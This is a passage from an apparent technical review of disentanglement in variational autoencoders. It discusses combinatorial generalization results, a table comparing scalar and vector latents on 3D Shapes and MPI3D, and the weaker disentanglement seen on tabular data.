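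The degree of disentanglement affected the type of error but not success. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while more disentangled ones drew a different shape that had appeared there in training. Montero and colleagues also trained a decoder directly on the true factor values, which form a perfectly disentangled code. This decoder failed to draw squares on the right too. The failure must therefore come at least partly from the decoder, which never learned to combine the factors in a general way.

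This seems to conflict with the earlier result in which a model reconstructed large objects at unfamiliar angles. That result came from a single selected model. It also involved two ordered factors, whose unseen values continued the pattern of the training data, whereas shape has no such order. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still describes the link between disentanglement and new combinations as unclear, and cites a study in which highly disentangled models failed when the factors interacted.

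Giving each factor more dimensions in the code may help more than separating the factors better. In *Vector-based Representation is the Key*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) replaced each latent dimension of FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE with a vector. They trained the models on a random tenth of the images, then trained a simple classifier on 500 labels and tested it on the other combinations of factors.

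| Data set and method | DCI: one number / vector | Accuracy on new combinations: one number / vector |
|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes, FactorVAE | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.39 / 0.96 |
| 3D Shapes, beta-TCVAE | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.47 / 0.98 |
| MPI3D, FactorVAE | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.71 |
| MPI3D, beta-TCVAE | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.45 / 0.78 |

Accuracy rose sharply in all four cases, but DCI fell in three of them, so the improvement cannot come mainly from better disentanglement as DCI measures it. A random split is also an easier test than removing every square from half the picture, because under a random split most unseen images have close neighbours in the training set.

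### Tables and recent applications

VAEs are now commonly used on tabular data to fill in missing values, detect anomalies and generate synthetic records. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of VAE on four tabular data sets and one image set, with three seeds each. Because the tables had no known factors, the researchers checked whether each latent dimension responded to a single group of related columns. By this measure, modularity was about 50% lower on tables than on images.

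They also moved each latent dimension through its usual range and recorded the average change in the output. For beta-VAE, this change was 0.133 on images but only 0.043 on tables. Pixels and table columns may not share a scale, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Models with smaller changes tended to have higher reconstruction error (a correlation of −0.886), which suggests that the penalty had removed useful information.

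Lang and colleagues offer the explanation that neighbouring pixels repeat much of the same information, so an image can survive strong compression, whereas the columns of a table often repeat little. A value of beta that works on images may therefore discard information that a table holds only once.

There is less evidence that disentanglement improves practical results on such data. Lang and colleagues cite 2025 applications to high-resolution image reconstruction and to interference in satellite navigation, but a successful application does not show that the extra penalty helped unless an ordinary VAE does worse on the same task. Their own method beat an ordinary VAE on synthetic tables, but they compared disentanglement scores and reconstruction error, not performance on a later task. Roy and colleagues did measure a later task, and found that models whose dimensions responded more selectively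 to one group of columns tended to support better classifiers. The correlation was 0.46, so selectivity would account for about a fifth of the variation in classifier quality.
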